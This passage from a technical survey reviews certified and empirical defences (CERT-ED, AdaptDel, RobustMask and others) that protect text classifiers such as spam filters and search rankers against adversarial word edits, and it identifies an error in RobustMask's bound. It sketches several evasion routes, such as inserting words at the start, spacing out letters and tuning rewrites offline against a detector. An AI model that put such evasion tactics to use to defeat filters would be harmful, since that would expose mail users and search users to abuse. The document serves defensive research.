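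*Text-CRS* (2023) offers certificates for insertion, deletion and reordering as well as synonyms, and reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. The certificates hold only within limits on how far the word vectors move and how many places the words shift in total. Huang and colleagues show that these limits are too tight to cover an arbitrary insertion. In a text with 40 places, a word inserted at the start pushes 39 others along by one and counts as moving 39 places itself, for a total of 78, but *Text-CRS* can certify at most 40 for such a text. It may still cover some insertions near the end, but an attacker can insert a word at the start instead.

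### Deleting words instead

CERT-ED solves the problem by deleting words, which leaves no gap. It deletes each word with probability d, independently of the others, and lets the shortened copies vote. When an attacker has inserted r words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability dʳ. What remains is a random selection from the original message, exactly as if there had been no attack. The share of correct votes is therefore at least p·dʳ, and with two classes the answer can't change as long as

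p·dʳ > 0.5

With d = 0.9 and a unanimous vote, this holds for six inserted words (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not for seven (0.48), wherever the attacker puts them.

For replaced words, the condition is the same as in RanMASK's safe version, with q = dʳ. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so a certificate for r replacements also covers any mix of r insertions, deletions and replacements.

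The tests used SpamAssassin, a collection of emails averaging 228 words, and the IMDB film reviews, which are about as long. The second column, calculated from the formula, shows the most edits that a unanimous vote could certify. The "certified" columns show the number of edits certified for the median text.

| Words deleted | Highest possible | SpamAssassin, clean accuracy | SpamAssassin, certified | IMDB, clean accuracy | IMDB, certified |
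|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | – | 93.5% | – |
| 80% | 3 | 97.8% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8% | 10 | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 68 | 84.2% | 25 | 68.0% | 6 |

The classifier does very well on spam. With 95% of the words masked, it receives only about eleven words of an average email, yet it is as accurate as with 80% masked. This suggests that the collection is easy, since almost any handful of words is enough to identify the spam. A scam written to resemble ordinary business mail would probably contain fewer telltale words.

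The text messages in the SMS synonym study averaged only 14.5 words, so deleting 90% of the words would leave one or two, and none in about a fifth of the copies.

These experiments split text at spaces, so a misspelling such as "w0rthwhile" counts as one edit, however many letters it changes. But spacing out "payment" as "p a y m e n t" takes seven edits, one replacement and six insertions, so a certificate for six edits doesn't cover it.

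### Long insertions and close votes

A certificate that covers ten edits gives little protection against a spammer who can add a paragraph. Tang and Li put a legitimate-looking sentence of 27 words in front of the Enron spam, which is more edits than the median certificate covers at any deletion rate in the table.

But the filter can also use the vote on the message it receives. Suppose d is 0.9 and 99% of the copies' votes are for "legitimate". If the filter would have blocked a message as spam, at least half of that message's votes would be for "spam". After an attacker added r harmless words, at least 0.5·dʳ of the votes would still be for "spam". With 37 added words that is just over 1%, but the received message got only 1%. So it can't have been made by adding 37 or fewer words to a message that the filter would have blocked.

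This is the insertion-only certificate in CERT-ED. A filter could use it by delivering messages with a lopsided vote and holding close ones for another check. This works only if ordinary mail usually gets lopsided votes, and it doesn't help with spam the filter would have missed anyway.

Scoring each sentence separately also gives a guarantee against whole added sentences, though it raises more false alarms. The guarantee holds however much text the spammer adds this way, but not if the spammer edits the pitch itself.

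### A deletion rate that depends on length

A long email can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the deletion rate with length. For a text of n words the rate is

max(0.9, 1 − k/n)

where k is set to a tenth of the average length, or about 23 words for SpamAssassin. An email with 230 words or fewer loses 90% of them and one with 460 words loses 95%, so both keep about 23. The proof is harder than before, because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. The method has to check every possible combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the certified number.

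On SpamAssassin, the average certificate rose from 5.0 edits with a fixed rate of 90% to 6.3 with the adaptive rate, at almost the same accuracy. AdaptDel+, a version that searches for the best rate for each range of lengths, reached 12.4 edits and 96.9% accuracy. Much of that second gain seems to come from deleting more words overall. The simpler version with a minimum rate of 95% reached 11.6 edits with slightly higher accuracy, 97.7%.

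The paper's headline improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude is in the number of different texts that a certificate covers. Each additional permitted edit to an email of this length multiplies that number by roughly ten million, since there are about 50,000 possible words and more than 200 places to put them. Thirty orders of magnitude therefore amount to only about four more word edits.

### Search attacks and running costs

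A certificate gives a minimum level of robustness, which the methods usually exceed. In the CERT-ED experiments, TextFooler reduced an undefended RoBERTa's accuracy on SpamAssassin from 97.6% to 36.2%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 95.5% when the defence deleted 90% of the words and 93.9% when it hid 90%. The attacker could query the defended classifier and see its confidence, but used standard attacks that don't average over the random choice of words.

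In the same tests, RanMASK kept 81.9% accuracy against the insertion version of BAE on film reviews and CERT-ED kept 71.1%, although only CERT-ED has a certificate for insertions. RanMASK probably did better because it is slower. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure, and most of the BAE attacks on RanMASK ran out of time. Deletion makes the copies shorter, so CERT-ED runs about three times as fast and the attacker gets more attempts.

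These defences are also slow. Predicting and certifying one SpamAssassin email using 5,000 copies took 13.9 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 1.9 seconds with AdaptDel+ on a data-centre GPU. A filter that only needs a prediction, not a certificate, can use fewer copies, but it still has to run the encoder on each one, whereas a coordinate mask needs only one run.

All of these experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked or shortened texts. The proofs hold for any classifier, including a fixed encoder with a small head. The certificates might well be smaller in that case, though, because an encoder that learned from whole sentences may produce poor embeddings for eleven unconnected words, and only the head can be retrained to compensate.

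### Masking only the suspicious words

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that classifies each text once, without the thousands of copies. During training, it inserts mask symbols into the texts, without removing any words, so that the classifier is trained to handle them. When a new text arrives, the method replaces suspicious tokens with the mask symbol before classifying it. Averaged over four datasets and four attacks, accuracy was 1.4 to 12.1 percentage points higher than with earlier defences.

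The paper includes a theoretical analysis, but these gains are measured, not certified. RanMASK's proof does not require knowing which words the attacker changed, while this method depends on finding them. If it misses a changed word, that word reaches the classifier unmasked. An attacker who knows how the method scores tokens can look for substitutes that it will not flag, so the gains against four attacks may not hold against one designed to evade the selection rule.

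### A ranking certificate with an error

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to move it into the top results. The method averages a document's relevance score over many masked copies. It reduced the success rate of PRADA, an attack that replaces words, from 57.4% to 16.7%, while search quality fell by only 1% to 2%. The paper also states that the method certifies more than 20% of the top ten results against changes to up to 30% of a document's words.

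That certificate uses a faulty bound. By the same reasoning as for RanMASK, an attacker can raise the average score by at most β(1 − q), where β is here the average score of the attacked copies that keep a changed word. The paper also multiplies this by 1/C(h, k), the probability of drawing one particular mask, even though q already accounts for the mask probabilities.

A two-word document with one word kept in each copy shows the error. Suppose a copy scores 1 if it contains "best" and 0 otherwise, and the attacker changes one word to "best". Half of the copies now score 1, so the average rises from 0 to 0.5. The correct bound is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the paper's is 0.25.

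The passages in the experiments averaged 58 words. If each copy keeps six of them, the extra factor makes the bound about 40 million times too small. Changing 30% of the words means changing 17, and 89% of the copies would then keep at least one changed word. With scores between 0 and 1, a valid certificate could require a gap of up to 0.89 between two neighbouring search results, and a gap that large is unlikely.

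The error doesn't affect the measured fall in PRADA's success. But without a valid certificate, that measurement doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it and searches for edits that raise the score under most masks.

### Watching the embedding while words are hidden

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (AAAI 2026) uses word masking to detect altered texts. It hides important words and measures how far the embedding moves. The method suits a fixed encoder because it works with embeddings and requires no retraining.

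This test has no proof of the kind RanMASK has, because it relies on the embeddings of altered texts moving differently from those of ordinary texts. An attacker who knows the test and has the same public encoder could compute the movements offline and discard every rewrite the test would flag. A fair evaluation would include that check in the attack and count how many successful rewrites remain.
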